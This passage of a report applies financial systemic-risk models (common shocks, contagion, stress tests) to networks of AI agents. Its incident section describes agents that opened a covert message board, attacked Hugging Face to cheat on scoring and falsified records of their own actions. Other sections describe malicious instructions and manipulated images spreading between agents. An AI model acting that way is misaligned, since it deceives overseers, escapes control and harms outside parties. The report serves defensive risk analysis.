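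A concentration index also ignores how reliable each model is. In the earlier example, five models, each with a 2 percent chance of a shock, gave an expected shortfall of 22.6 at the 95 percent level. A single model with a 0.5 percent chance would give 11. At the 99 percent level, the single model has the larger expected shortfall, 51 compared with 28.8 for the five models. Whether to concentrate on the most reliable model therefore depends partly on how extreme a loss the operator wants to guard against.

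### When agents follow one another

So far each agent has reacted only to its own task and the common shock. Agents that read one another's work may also copy what the others do. Nagaraj and Lee add a term to the harm equation for this, so that each agent's harm rises by a fraction λ of the other agents' average harm. Averaging over all agents gives

average harm = *J* + λ × average harm + average own harm,

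so the average is (*J* + average own harm)/(1 − λ). Economists call 1/(1 − λ) a social multiplier. If λ is 0.5, a shock of 100 leads the agents to add another 50 by copying one another, then 25, and so on until the total reaches 200. In the example with one shared model, the expected shortfall doubles from 41 to 82 and the expected harm from 3 to 6.

With a constant λ, copying amplifies a common shock but doesn't create one. Without a common shock, variation in the agents' own harm still averages out, and the average harm in a large fleet settles at a fixed value, μ/(1 − λ), which is higher than it would be without copying.

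This changes if agents defer to one another more under stress. Suppose no two agents share a model, prompt or tool, and each agent's own harm averages 1. Suppose also that λ is 0.2 in normal conditions and 0.6 under stress, and that stress has a probability of 2 percent. Average harm is then 1/0.8 = 1.25 in normal conditions and 1/0.4 = 2.5 under stress. The overall mean is 1.275, but the expected shortfall at the 95 percent level is 0.6 × 1.25 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.75. Adding more agents does not reduce this shortfall.

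The same stress reaches all the agents at the same time, so they do share something, although Nagaraj and Lee present the result as common risk among agents that hold nothing in common. The result is best read as a warning that a common factor can enter through the way agents interact, which an inventory of models would miss. The effect in this example is also modest. The expected shortfall is 37 percent above the mean, whereas with the shared model it was almost fourteen times the mean. The effect becomes large only if deference under stress is nearly complete. With λ at 0.95, the expected shortfall would be 8.75.

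One possible remedy is to divide the agents into groups that interact only among themselves. In a simulation where λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6, Nagaraj and Lee found that using 16 groups cut the amount by which expected shortfall exceeds the mean from 0.121 to 0.023, and using 64 groups cut it to 0.011. This works only if stress hits each group independently, but a market panic or a large outage would hit many groups at once.

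Hansen and Lee (2025), as summarised by Nagaraj and Lee, tested whether AI agents follow one another by repeating a herding experiment with language models in place of the original financial professionals. Each trader received a private signal about an asset and saw what earlier traders had done. The models followed their private signal 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. Information cascades, in which traders ignore their own signals and follow the crowd, accounted for 0 to 9 percent of the models' decisions and about 20 percent of the professionals'.

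This suggests that λ is low by default, but it also depends on the operator's instructions. When Hansen and Lee told the models to maximise profit, the models began to join profitable cascades, though they passed up most of them. The models also made more cascade trades that lost money. In another test, Hansen and Lee swapped the colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, but left the stated probabilities unchanged. About a quarter of all decisions were then outright errors, such as buying on bad news. Agents that all misread the same display would fail together without copying one another.

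Nagaraj and Lee call their assumption that deference rises under stress a conjecture, and none of the experiments they cite tests it. They suggest repeating the herding experiment with less time, conflicting signals or a higher penalty for being wrong alone. As with ΔCoVaR, operating logs alone would not reveal the cause of joint errors. An operator could tell imitation from a shared flaw by hiding other agents' work from a random selection of agents and checking whether their errors still coincide.

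### Harm that no one can undo

Nagaraj and Lee apply the common-shock argument to irreversible actions, such as deleting a database that has no backup. Suppose each such action causes harm θ. An agent takes it with probability φ₀ in normal conditions, and a share *g* of the agents take it with the higher probability φ during a common shock. Preventive controls of strength *c*, between 0 and 1, remove that share of the increase. In a large fleet, the expected shortfall of average irreversible harm tends to

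θφ₀ + θ × *g* × (φ − φ₀) × (1 − *c*) × *p*/(1 − τ).

Suppose θ is 100, φ₀ is 1 percent, φ is 50 percent and every agent is exposed. The shock probability and tail level are the same as before. Without prevention, the result is 1 + 19.6 = 20.6. Exposing only half of the agents lowers it to 10.8, and so does prevention of strength 0.5. Combining the two lowers it to 5.9.

Detection does not appear in the formula because Nagaraj and Lee define detective controls as those that act only after the irreversible action. Their conclusion that no amount of detection can lower this floor follows from that definition. The common-shock theorem already showed that the floor does not shrink with fleet size. The new theorem adds the trade-off between prevention and exposure, which affect the floor only through the product *g* × (1 − *c*). This could help an operator divide a budget between improving prevention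 and reducing exposure, if real controls weaken the shock proportionally, as the formula assumes.

As they concede for a single agent, the case for prevention is weaker if reviewers can block an action before it takes effect, which reviewers do in their simulation. Their better argument for prevention is about volume. With review alone, the simulation left a 0.066 percent chance of a catastrophe per session, which would mean about 660 catastrophes a year for an operator with a million sessions a year.

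Detection can lower the floor a great deal, but only if it keeps working during the shock. If reviewers blocked 90 percent of irreversible actions in all conditions, the floor would fall from 20.6 to about 2.1. If their rate dropped to 30 percent during the shock, as in the earlier example of an overloaded review team, the floor would be 14.1.

AI reviewers would be harder to overload, but they may share the agents' mistakes. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared errors as correct. The effect was especially strong for models from the grader's own company. Operators should therefore test an AI reviewer on the mistakes their agents actually make, since a high score on other errors is weak evidence that it would catch a shared one.

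## Contagion through the links between agents

Contagion, unlike a common shock, begins when one agent fails and the failure spreads to others. Economists study contagion among banks by mapping who owes money to whom, assuming one bank fails, and working out who loses money. To do the same for AI agents, an analyst needs a different rule for what passes along a link and a map of links that may form only while the agents are running.

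### How losses travel between banks

Most of the bank models build on work by Eisenberg and Noe (2001), who asked how much each bank can pay when some banks cannot pay in full. Their model has three rules, which *Rethinking Financial Contagion* (2016) lists as limited liability, absolute priority and proportionality. A bank never pays more than it has, its creditors come before its owners, and if it cannot pay everyone it gives each creditor the same fraction of what it owes. Each bank's total payment is therefore

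payment = the smaller of (what it owes) and (its own cash + what other banks pay it).

What each bank can pay depends on what other banks pay it, so Eisenberg and Noe calculate the payments in rounds. They first assume that all banks pay in full, then check which banks could not, lower those banks' payments, and check again.

Suppose bank A owes bank B 10 and has only 4. Bank B owes bank C 10 and has 3 of its own.

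| Round | A pays B | B pays C |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that everyone pays in full | 10 | 10 |
| A has only 4 | 4 | 10 |
| B has only 3 + 4 | 4 | 7 |

C receives 7, and another round would change nothing. According to *Systemic Risk in a Unifying Framework for Cascading Processes on Networks* (2009), the procedure never needs more rounds than there are firms.

A's shortfall of 6 doesn't grow as it passes through B to C. If A had paid in full, B would have had 3 in capital left over for its owners. The owners lose that 3, and C loses the other 3.

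Debts can also run in a circle. If C owed A 5, then A could pay 9, B could pay its full 10, and C could pay its 5. Only A would fail. The analyst has to solve for all the banks' payments together, which requires knowing every debt. Even so, *Clearing Sections of Lattice Liability Networks* (2025) reports that central banks around the world have built such models into their stress tests.

Real bankruptcies also destroy value through legal costs and hurried sales. Gai and Kapadia (2010) assume the worst case, in which the creditors of a failed bank recover nothing. In the chain above, A would then pay nothing, B would fail and also pay nothing, and C would lose all 10.

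Gai and Kapadia's model is a threshold cascade, in which a bank fails once its losses exceed its capital. Suppose a bank has capital of 3 and has lent 20 in equal parts to four others. Each loan is worth 5, so the bank fails if a single borrower does. If it had spread the 20 over ten borrowers, it would survive one failure but not two. Gai and Kapadia call a bank vulnerable if the failure of one borrower is enough to make it fail. The branching ratio is the average number of vulnerable lenders that a failed bank has. When it is above one, failures can spread through much of the system. Gai and Kapadia found that extra links can make large cascades rarer but cause the ones that still occur to reach almost every bank.

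Acemoglu and colleagues (2015) found a similar reversal that depends on the size of the shock. In an invented example, ten banks each have capital of 3. One fails, and its creditors share the loss equally.

| Loss to creditors | Further failures if all ten banks are linked | Further failures in two separate groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 4 |
| 36 | 9 | 4 |

If nine banks share a loss of 18, each loses 2 and survives. If only four share it, each loses 4.5 and fails. A loss of 36 would make all nine fail if they shared it, but if it fell on a separate group of four, only those four would fail.

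These models record contagion only when a bank fails. DebtRank, which Battiston and colleagues introduced in 2012, also counts losses that fall short of failure. Suppose a borrower loses 40 percent of its capital, and a lender's claim on it equals half the lender's capital. DebtRank marks down the lender's capital by half of 40 percent, or 20 percent. The lender's creditors then take a smaller markdown, and so on. Each bank passes on its distress only once, so the same loss isn't counted repeatedly when banks lend to one another in a loop. The final score is the share of the system's economic value that the initial distress puts at risk.

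### What changes when the members are agents

A bank that fails divides a fixed loss among its creditors, but an agent that sends a false figure to nine others passes the whole error to each of them. The part of Acemoglu's result in which more links stabilise a network, by making each share of the loss smaller, therefore does not apply to agents. Links can still help by letting an agent compare several sources, but only if those sources did not all copy the same mistake.

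Links between agents are also less stable than loans between banks. A loan has a contract, an amount and a repayment date, but an agent may call tools or contact other agents in ways its operator never expected. Errors can also outlast the agent that made them. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents store unverified claims in shared memory, where other agents later use them as premises. Unlike a bad debt, which a bank writes off once, a false claim can keep misleading new agents until someone deletes it.

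The biggest difference from financial contagion is that a receiving agent can detect an error and correct it, whereas B in the chain could do nothing about A's missing payment. An agent might check a suspicious figure against the original document, or it might accept the figure and add a mistake of its own. An analyst therefore needs to know the probability that an error will pass through each link, instead of an amount owed.

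It is also less obvious when an agent has "failed". *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracks how a single false statement spreads, counting an agent as having adopted the statement when it comes to rely on it. The system reaches "false consensus" when the share of agents that have adopted the statement stays above a set threshold for a set number of rounds. The duration requirement matters because agents may repeat an error briefly and then drop it.

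Clearing still suits agents that owe each other money. DebtRank is easier to adapt to other harms because it allows partial damage. If an agent takes half its inputs from another agent, and 40 percent of those inputs are wrong, about 20 percent of its work is affected unless it checks them.

### When a small failure becomes an outbreak

Nagaraj and Lee use a percolation model, which researchers also apply to epidemics. They treat each link as open with some probability and calculate how many agents a compromise can reach through open links. If each agent has *c* links on average, and a compromise crosses each one with probability *q*, the branching ratio is β = *cq*.

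Below a ratio of 1, the compromise dies out. At 0.8, the first agent affects 0.8 others on average, those affect 0.64, and so on, for a total of about five agents however large the network is. Above 1, it may reach a fixed share *S* of all agents, where

*S* = 1 − e^(−β*S*).

An agent escapes only if none of its links to affected agents carries the compromise, which has probability e^(−β*S*). *S* is 31 percent at a ratio of 1.2 and 80 percent at a ratio of 2. *S* is also the chance that a compromise starting at a random agent causes a large outbreak. At a ratio of 1.2, about seven in ten compromises barely spread, so an operator could see several harmless incidents and wrongly conclude that the network is safe.

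Nagaraj and Lee then add a second kind of link. On the technical layer, a compromise spreads through shared tools, passwords or access. On the persuasion layer, a compromised agent sends another agent a harmful request disguised as an authorised one. The second agent has no technical fault and acts on the request using its own legitimate permissions.

Suppose each agent has four technical links, and a compromise crosses each one 20 percent of the time. A compromised agent then compromises an average of 0.8 others through these links. Suppose it can also message eight others, each of which accepts a harmful request 5 percent of the time, which adds an average of 0.4. Both ratios are below 1, but they add up to 1.2, so an outbreak can reach 31 percent of the agents. A security team that examined only the technical links would measure 0.8 and wrongly conclude that the network is safe.

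The two ratios can be added only if a persuaded agent goes on to spread the compromise on both layers. If it can only persuade others, the larger ratio, here 0.8, determines how far the compromise spreads, and the average incident would end after about eight agents. Nagaraj and Lee think addition is usually right in a shared workspace, where the harmful action may itself be writing to a file that other agents read. They recommend the sum as a cautious upper estimate. No experiment has yet shown which case describes real agents.

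The standard defence is to divide the network into isolated groups. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation with a ratio of 2, dividing the agents into 16 groups cut the largest outbreak from 80 percent of the network to 5 percent. They show that this fails if the operator separates only the technical links and the persuasion ratio is above 1 by itself, because messages carry the outbreak between groups.

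Persuasion can make the division ineffective even when the ratio for persuasion alone is below 1. The table applies the same equation to the 0.8 and 0.4 example, with four groups.

| Change to the network | Combined ratio | Largest outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 31% |
| Technical links rearranged to stay within groups, same number per agent | 1.2 | 31% |
| Technical links between groups deleted and not replaced | 0.6 | A few agents |
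| Both kinds of link rearranged to stay within groups, same number per agent | 1.2 | 8% |

Rearranging the technical links does not contain the contagion, because each affected agent still affects 1.2 others on average, some of them in other groups. Deleting links works because it lowers that average. Operators should therefore check whether a plan to segment the network reduces the number of links or only moves them.

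Even separating both layers limits an outbreak only if it starts in one place. An attacker who starts an outbreak in each of the 16 groups reaches the same 80 percent as before. Separation doesn't limit a common shock either, because the shock starts in every group at once.

Persuasion weakens the previous section's result on irreversible harm too. That result assumed a fixed share *g* of agents exposed to a common shock. If exposed agents can talk others into the same position, the final share *g*′ solves

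*g*′ = 1 − (1 − *g*)e^(−β*g*′).

At a ratio of 0.8, an initial share of 5 percent grows to 17 percent, and halving the initial share lowers the final share to 10 percent. At a ratio of 1.2, 5 percent grows to 44 percent, and halving the initial share lowers the final share only to 39 percent. At the higher ratio, limiting which agents can message which others helps more than reducing the initial exposure.

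The two layers also need different controls. Running several models makes a technical attack less likely to cross a link, because attackers usually write it for one piece of software. A misleading request is written for a task, so it may work on many models. Nagaraj and Lee suggest marking whether an instruction comes from the agent's own user or another agent, and preventing requests between agents from carrying the user's permissions.

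Nagaraj and Lee's model places links at random, but many agent networks have a coordinator linked to every other agent. Suppose 90 percent of agents have two links and 10 percent have 22. The average is still four, and if a compromise has a 20 percent chance of crossing each link, the random model gives a ratio of 0.8. But a compromise is more likely to reach a well-connected agent, which then passes it to many others. The standard correction for this raises the ratio to 2.4. They acknowledge that the exact threshold depends on the shape of the network, but their simple formula could miss the danger entirely in networks with coordinators.

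### How far errors spread in experiments

Experiments on language-model agents have had mixed results on whether errors grow or shrink as they pass from one agent to another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) includes a small experiment on 100 BuzzFeed news articles that illustrates how accuracy can decline when AI models repeatedly rewrite a text. A model given only a rewritten version cannot restore a fact that an earlier rewrite dropped.

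Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that later agents can also reduce errors. They ran 500 chains on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers split the 1,250 answers into claims, then used both a fixed formula and a language model to score how poorly reference facts supported them. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, meaning the claims were better supported, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The later agents may have removed some true statements along with the false ones, or replaced precise claims with vaguer ones that are harder to fault.

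This result doesn't rule out an outbreak, because each step of a chain added only one new agent. The score fell by about a fifth at each handoff. If 80 percent of an error survives each handoff and every agent passes its answer to two new agents, the branching ratio is 1.6. That figure is only an illustration, since the score is not strictly a survival probability. Researchers could estimate the branching ratio better by planting one false claim and counting how many agents adopt it.

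Deliberate attacks spread more reliably than honest mistakes because the attacker can design the message to be passed on. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study that simulated networks of up to one million image-reading agents. A single manipulated image spread through routine exchanges between agents, and the number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of affected agents doubles at every step, one agent becomes a million in 20 steps. In another 2024 study, Lee and Tiwari showed that malicious instructions can also spread as text alone, with each compromised agent forwarding them to others.

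Together, these experiments suggest that a network's branching ratio depends on what is spreading, whether the receiver can check it, and how many others read the result. An operator could measure a low ratio for factual mistakes in a network that is still vulnerable to a malicious request.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents in separate test environments, intending each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines what happened next. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an internal service that supplied them with software. Between July 8 and July 13, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly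 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

Thousands of OpenAI's agents all had access to the same service and could leave traces there for others to find. A map based on OpenAI's design would have shown no links between them, so any model of contagion would have given a branching ratio of zero. Among 1,200 agents, one such service could connect about 719,000 pairs. A practical map would treat the shared service as a member of the network and draw one link from it to each agent.

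OpenAI had seen signs of this link before the attack. According to its technical report, agents began leaving each other notes in the same service in May. On June 27, staff traced unusual activity to a test in which agents were using the service as a message board, but decided that the test could continue. After the service broke down on July 4, OpenAI took it offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on July 7, before the executives in charge of the response had recognised the importance of the message board. By July 8, agents had found a new way to exchange messages through the same service, so removing the known link had not stopped them from communicating.

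The incident also shows that two ideas can spread very differently through the same group. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined in. Only about 7 percent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied used a shared technique for falsifying records of their own actions. Some agents may have had no use for the technique, so comparing the two figures doesn't reliably show which idea was more persuasive.

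These rates probably overstate how fast a harmful idea would spread among ordinary agents. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a single research model, so they were likely to find the same arguments convincing. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the tests. Many agents also had tasks they could not complete honestly, which gave them the same reason to cheat. Contagion and common exposure both played a part, and the records do not show how much each contributed.

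### What a map of agents would need

To follow a failure from agent to agent, an investigator has to know which agent wrote each message, which agents read it and what they did next. This requires giving each agent an identity that stays the same through restarts and updates, and logging messages, tool use and changes to shared files. Recording what agents read is as important as recording what they send, because a note on a message board has no named recipient.

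Wijk and colleagues had much of this information and still found the work difficult. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits in six days. They had to estimate when actions took place. OpenAI estimated that the main message board contained at least 95 percent of the unauthorised messages sent through the service, but agents had also used other channels. Agents had falsified actions in some transcripts, so operators should keep logs where agents cannot change them. The investigators also relied on AI agents to read most of the material and found errors in the agents' analysis.

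Bank supervisors also work with incomplete information, often knowing how much each bank has lent and borrowed in total but not who lent to whom. *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2019) calls full knowledge of the network a strong assumption. The traditional way to estimate the individual loans, called maximum entropy, spreads them as evenly as the totals allow. It estimates the loan from one bank to another as the lender's total lending times the borrower's total borrowing, divided by all lending in the system.

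Suppose banks A and B have each lent 10, and banks C and D have each borrowed 10. Maximum entropy gives four loans of 5. Anand and colleagues instead proposed looking for the fewest links that fit the totals, which here gives two loans of 10, for example from A to C and from B to D. If C then fails and its lenders recover nothing, A and B each lose 5 under maximum entropy, whereas with those two loans A loses 10 and B loses nothing.

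| Capital of each lender | Lenders that fail, evenly spread loans | Lenders that fail, fewest links |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |

Neither method is always more cautious. Mistrulli (2011) compared maximum entropy with the actual loans between Italian banks and found that the method often understated contagion but could also overstate it. Analysts can use both methods to get a range, or simulate many possible networks that match the totals, as Gandy and Veraart do.

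For agents, the totals could be the number of messages each one sends and receives. Two companies whose agents deal with each other could also compare their logs, since each message should appear in both, as a loan appears in the accounts of both lender and borrower. This would help fill gaps between known agents. It would not have revealed the message board, because the official number of messages between the agents was zero. Unusual traffic to the shared service was a better clue.

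An operator can also look for links directly by placing harmless, recognisable false statements in a test copy of the network and tracing where they turn up. This would reveal unexpected links and measure how often agents adopt what they read. The operator would need many trials to learn whether the branching ratio is below 1. Suppose each agent has four readers, and a reader adopts the planted statement in 20 of 100 trials. The estimated ratio is 0.8, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.2. With 1,000 trials and the same adoption rate, the interval narrows to between 0.7 and 0.9.

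## Stress tests for groups of agents

Planting a false statement in a test copy of a network shows how easily one error spreads, while a stress test applies a severe shock to the whole network and measures the total harm. The earlier methods depend on how likely a shock to every agent is, which nobody knows. A stress test avoids this problem by assuming that the shock has happened. A network that fails may still be safe in practice if the scenario almost never occurs, but the test cannot show how often it does.

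### How supervisors test banks

A supervisory stress test has four steps. The supervisor writes a scenario, usually a deep recession with paths for unemployment, house prices and interest rates. The bank or the supervisor projects the bank's income and losses in that scenario. The supervisor then compares the bank's remaining capital with a pass mark. Finally, the supervisor acts on the result, for example by setting a higher capital requirement or limiting dividends.

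Suppose a bank has capital of 120 and assets of 1,000, after weighting each asset by its risk, so its capital ratio is 12 percent. In the scenario it loses 95 on loans and trading and earns 35 from its other business. That leaves capital of 60, or 6 percent of its weighted assets, and the bank passes because the American minimum is 4.5 percent. American rules add roughly the 6-point fall in the ratio to that minimum, so the bank has to hold about 10.5 percent in normal times.

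Stress tests spread after the 2008 crisis, according to *Stress tests and ways forward*, a lecture giving the personal views of Hałaj, a stress tester at the European Central Bank (ECB). American authorities used a stress test in 2009 to measure how much capital large banks lacked, and EU law now requires the ECB to run one at least once a year.

Choosing a scenario's severity is difficult even with good records. Hałaj compares the deposit withdrawals the ECB assumed in its 2019 liquidity test with real episodes since 2004. The real withdrawals may have been larger than those in the test's extreme scenario, although the comparison leaves out three outliers. Operators of AI agents have no comparable list of past episodes.

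The liquidity test measures a bank's survival period, which ends on the first day that withdrawals exceed the cash the bank can raise. The same measure would suit networks of agents. In the earlier example of an overloaded review team, an incident sends reviewers 600 actions an hour and they can examine 200, so the queue grows by 400 an hour. If the operator can hold 1,000 actions in the queue before it must stop the agents or let actions through unchecked, the network survives for two and a half hours.

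### The same steps for agents

| Step | Bank | Agent network |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Deep recession | Faulty model update, or a malicious message in a file that many agents read |
| Projection | Models estimate income and losses | Copies of the agents run in a sandbox while testers count the harm |
| Pass mark | Minimum capital ratio | A limit for each kind of harm, and a separate limit on irreversible harm |
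| Consequence | More capital or lower dividends | Fewer permissions, more review or a delayed launch |

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which agents cannot affect real systems. Tomašev and colleagues propose one for markets where agents trade with one another. Agents would get outside data through approved gateways instead of the open web, and people would check their code, payments and messages before these reached real systems. The proposal is for everyday operation, but a stress test needs the same barriers. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents got around such barriers through a shared software service, so testers have to treat the services that support the sandbox as part of the network under test.

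Each run counts as one observation, however many agents it includes, because the shock hits them all together. If an operator runs a 1,000-agent scenario 60 times and no run exceeds the harm limit, it has 60 observations and can say with 95 percent confidence that the network would exceed the limit in fewer than about 5 percent of such shocks.

Running everything at full scale from the start would be expensive, and dangerous if the sandbox leaked. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm, starting with simulations and continuing into deployment. Throughout, testers analyse records of the agents' behaviour, compare the system with suitable baselines and have people attack it to find weaknesses. Reid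 and colleagues argue that no single method is reliable enough, so confidence should come from several methods that support the same conclusion.

The report lists six ways groups of agents can fail. Earlier sections covered some of them, such as cascading errors and agents that share a model's weaknesses. Others suggest different scenarios. Agents may wrongly assume that a colleague knows something. Testers could provoke this by withholding a document from one agent and watching whether the others notice. Agents may also pursue individual goals that are sensible but conflict. A tester could give the agents of three departments separate targets and a shared budget too small to meet them all.

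The staged method covers only part of a stress test. Reid and colleagues assume that one organisation controls every agent. They estimate how likely a failure is but leave each organisation to judge its severity, so an operator would have to add the harm limits itself. They also focus more on unreliable agents than deceptive ones, reasoning in July 2025 that most organisations' risks then came from agents' limited ability. A year later, agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified records of their own actions, so testers can no longer trust an agent's account of a test.

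### Why average conditions mislead

Multiplying the average probability, severity and reach of a harmful action takes less work than the full test, but it understates the harm because one attack can raise all three at once. Banks face a similar problem, called wrong-way risk, when a trading partner owes them more just as it becomes more likely to default.

In this invented example, an attack is under way in 10 percent of hours. Severity is the share of the damage that nobody can undo.

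| | Calm | Attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a harmful action | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Severity | 20% | 50% | 23% |
| Reach (records) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Expected harm per hour (records) | 4 | 100 | 13.6 |

Multiplying the three averages gives 7.1 records an hour, about half the true figure of 13.6. During an attack the harm is 14 times what the operator would have calculated.

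In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the expected financial loss is $1,775 per session, 2.1 times the $838 that the averages imply. In the 3 percent of sessions under attack, the chance of a harmful financial action at each step rises from 0.4 to 18 percent, less of the harm is recoverable, and reach grows two and a half times. One session in a thousand loses more than $373,084, 210 times the expected loss. These figures depend on parameters that Nagaraj and Lee chose, so they show how large the error from using averages can be but don't measure it in any real network.

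In the same simulation, 98 percent of the worst 1 percent of sessions were under attack. A tester who sampled sessions at random would spend 97 percent of the effort on calm ones and learn little about the worst cases. A stress test covers only the sessions where the factors rise together.

Calm conditions can also make a control look better than it is. If each step has a chance *h* of a harmful action, the chance of at least one in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. This chance levels off as *T* grows, because an extra step matters only if no harmful action has happened yet. The table applies the formula to the simulation's two values of *h*.

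| Steps before review | Calm | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4% | 69.6% |
| 12 | 4.7% | 90.8% |
| 24 | 9.2% | 99.1% |

If an operator reviews its agents every 6 steps instead of every 12, the probability of a harmful action halves in calm conditions but falls by less than a quarter during an attack. The expected number of harmful actions halves in both cases, so more frequent review still helps limit total damage. It is much less useful against harms that a single action can cause, such as the loss of the only copy of a database.

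Nagaraj and Lee also tested which scenarios break a network. They chose controls that were adequate under their basic assumptions and kept them unchanged while strengthening the attacker in several ways. Doubling the share of attacked sessions pushed financial loss and irreversible harm over their limits. Strengthening the attacker moderately in every way at once broke every limit, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3. A scenario that takes one factor to an extreme may therefore be easier to pass than one that increases all of them moderately.

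Raising the correlation between attacks on different sessions from 0.55 to 0.80 broke none of the limits. Each limit applied to a single session, and correlation changes how many sessions fail together without changing what happens in each one. To detect joint failures, a test also needs a limit for the whole network.

### When operators react to one another

Most bank stress tests examine one sector at a time and assume that each bank's balance sheet stays fixed. Hałaj notes that this assumption makes banks easier to compare, but real banks would sell assets and change their business during a crisis lasting one to three years. Those reactions could make the crisis worse for others.

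The Bank of England included such reactions in its system-wide exploratory scenario, completed in 2024. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and clearing houses. The Bank described a sudden market shock and asked each firm what it would do, such as which assets it would sell and how much it would try to borrow. It then worked out the combined effect of these plans and asked the firms to respond again. Individual firms could not pass or fail, because the Bank wanted to learn how markets would behave. The exercise found that some firms expected to borrow more from banks than the banks were willing to lend.

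Operators of AI agents could find the same kind of mismatch. Suppose ten companies each test what would happen if a data service they all use failed. Each company's agents send the service a total of 1,000 requests a minute, and each company plans to switch to the same backup. The backup can handle 4,000 extra requests a minute, so every company passes when tested alone. When all ten switch together, they send 10,000 requests and 6,000 fail. If the agents retry the failed requests while continuing their normal work, they send 16,000 in the next minute and 12,000 fail. The retries make the backlog grow, although each agent is following a reasonable rule.

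Testers can copy the agents and watch them react, whereas the Bank of England had to rely on what firms said they would do. Companies may refuse to hand over copies that contain their instructions and customer data, but each could run its copies in its own sandbox and connect it to the others, so that only the agents' messages pass between companies. The copies would also need the live agents' memory and shared files, since an agent with an empty memory may react differently.

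A stress test scenario can begin without a failure. Darius and colleagues describe a hypothetical electricity grid in which AI agents trade power, and identify four patterns that could emerge from their interaction. They based the scenario on existing research and did not run a test, but each pattern could be the basis for one.

| Pattern | Possible test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Herding | Give all trading agents the same wrong forecast of demand | Prices or power flows swing beyond safe limits |
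| Tacit collusion | Run the market for a long period without a shock | Prices settle well above a competitive benchmark |
| Chaotic markets | Repeat a run with tiny changes to the starting conditions | The runs soon end up in very different states |
| Emergent communication | Change or block the agents' messages | Agents coordinate in ways that their visible messages don't explain |

Only the herding test resembles an ordinary stress test. A one-hour test that counts broken agents would not detect tacit collusion, because collusion develops slowly and every agent may be working as designed. Darius and colleagues distinguish sudden catastrophes, such as a blackout, from slow damage, such as the growing polarisation they attribute to social media. Testers need to choose a test's duration according to how quickly the harm develops.

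There are fewer published results than proposals. The simulated markets in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, described earlier, are close to a herding test, but they don't estimate how trading agents would affect a power grid.

### Starting from failure

An ordinary stress test can only reveal weaknesses to scenarios its designers thought of. The American banks that failed in 2023 were vulnerable to rising interest rates, whereas recession scenarios usually assume that rates fall. A reverse stress test starts with a bank's failure and works backward to the conditions that would cause it. Nagaraj and Lee consider this method especially suitable for AI agents because analysts cannot list the dangerous scenarios in advance.

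The overloaded review team is a simple example. Suppose reviewers can examine 200 actions an hour, chosen at random, and the operator defines failure as more than 50 unblocked harmful actions an hour. Let *N* be the number of actions an hour, *s* the share that are harmful, and *c* the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch when they examine them. When *N* is above 200, *s* × (*N* − 200*c*) harmful actions get through each hour. The breaking point is where this equals 50.

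| Harmful share | Caught on examination | Actions an hour at failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 680 |
| 20% | 90% | 430 |
| 20% | 60% | 370 |

The team normally receives 120 actions an hour. An attacker would need to raise that volume almost sixfold if they changed nothing else, or about threefold if they also doubled the harmful share and made harmful actions harder to recognise.

A real network has no such formula, so testers would have to search by running many combinations of faults in the sandbox. Six factors at three levels each give 729 combinations, and running each one 20 times would take 14,580 runs. Testers can shorten the search by starting with the least demanding attacks. Nagaraj and Lee suggest ranking scenarios by how demanding they are for the attacker, taking into account effort, skill and the risk of detection. The most useful result is then the least demanding attack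 that breaks the network, which may be a broad and moderate campaign. Nagaraj and Lee have no data on how demanding attacks are, so security testers would have to estimate it.

The same reasoning can set the pass mark. Suppose an operator runs a million sessions a year and will accept one irreversible catastrophe in ten years. The chance per session must then be no more than one in ten million, which is 6,600 times lower than the rate with human review in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation. To confirm this with 95 percent confidence, the operator would need about 30 million test sessions without a catastrophe. Testing alone can't establish safety at this level, so the operator would need some other reason to believe the catastrophic action is impossible, such as the agent having no permission to take it.

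A search that finds no breaking point proves little, because it covers only the factors that testers chose to vary. If OpenAI had run such a search before July 2026 and assumed that its agents could not communicate, no combination of the other factors would have produced a coordinated attack.

### Comparing estimates from above and below

Estimating the same risk in two ways can help find missing factors. A bottom-up test starts with each bank's loans or each agent's permissions and adds up the harm. A top-down model ignores these details and projects the total from a few broad indicators. Nagaraj and Lee's example is CLASS, a model by Hirtle and colleagues (2016) that uses a few economic variables to project how banks would perform under stress. It serves as an independent check on the detailed tests.

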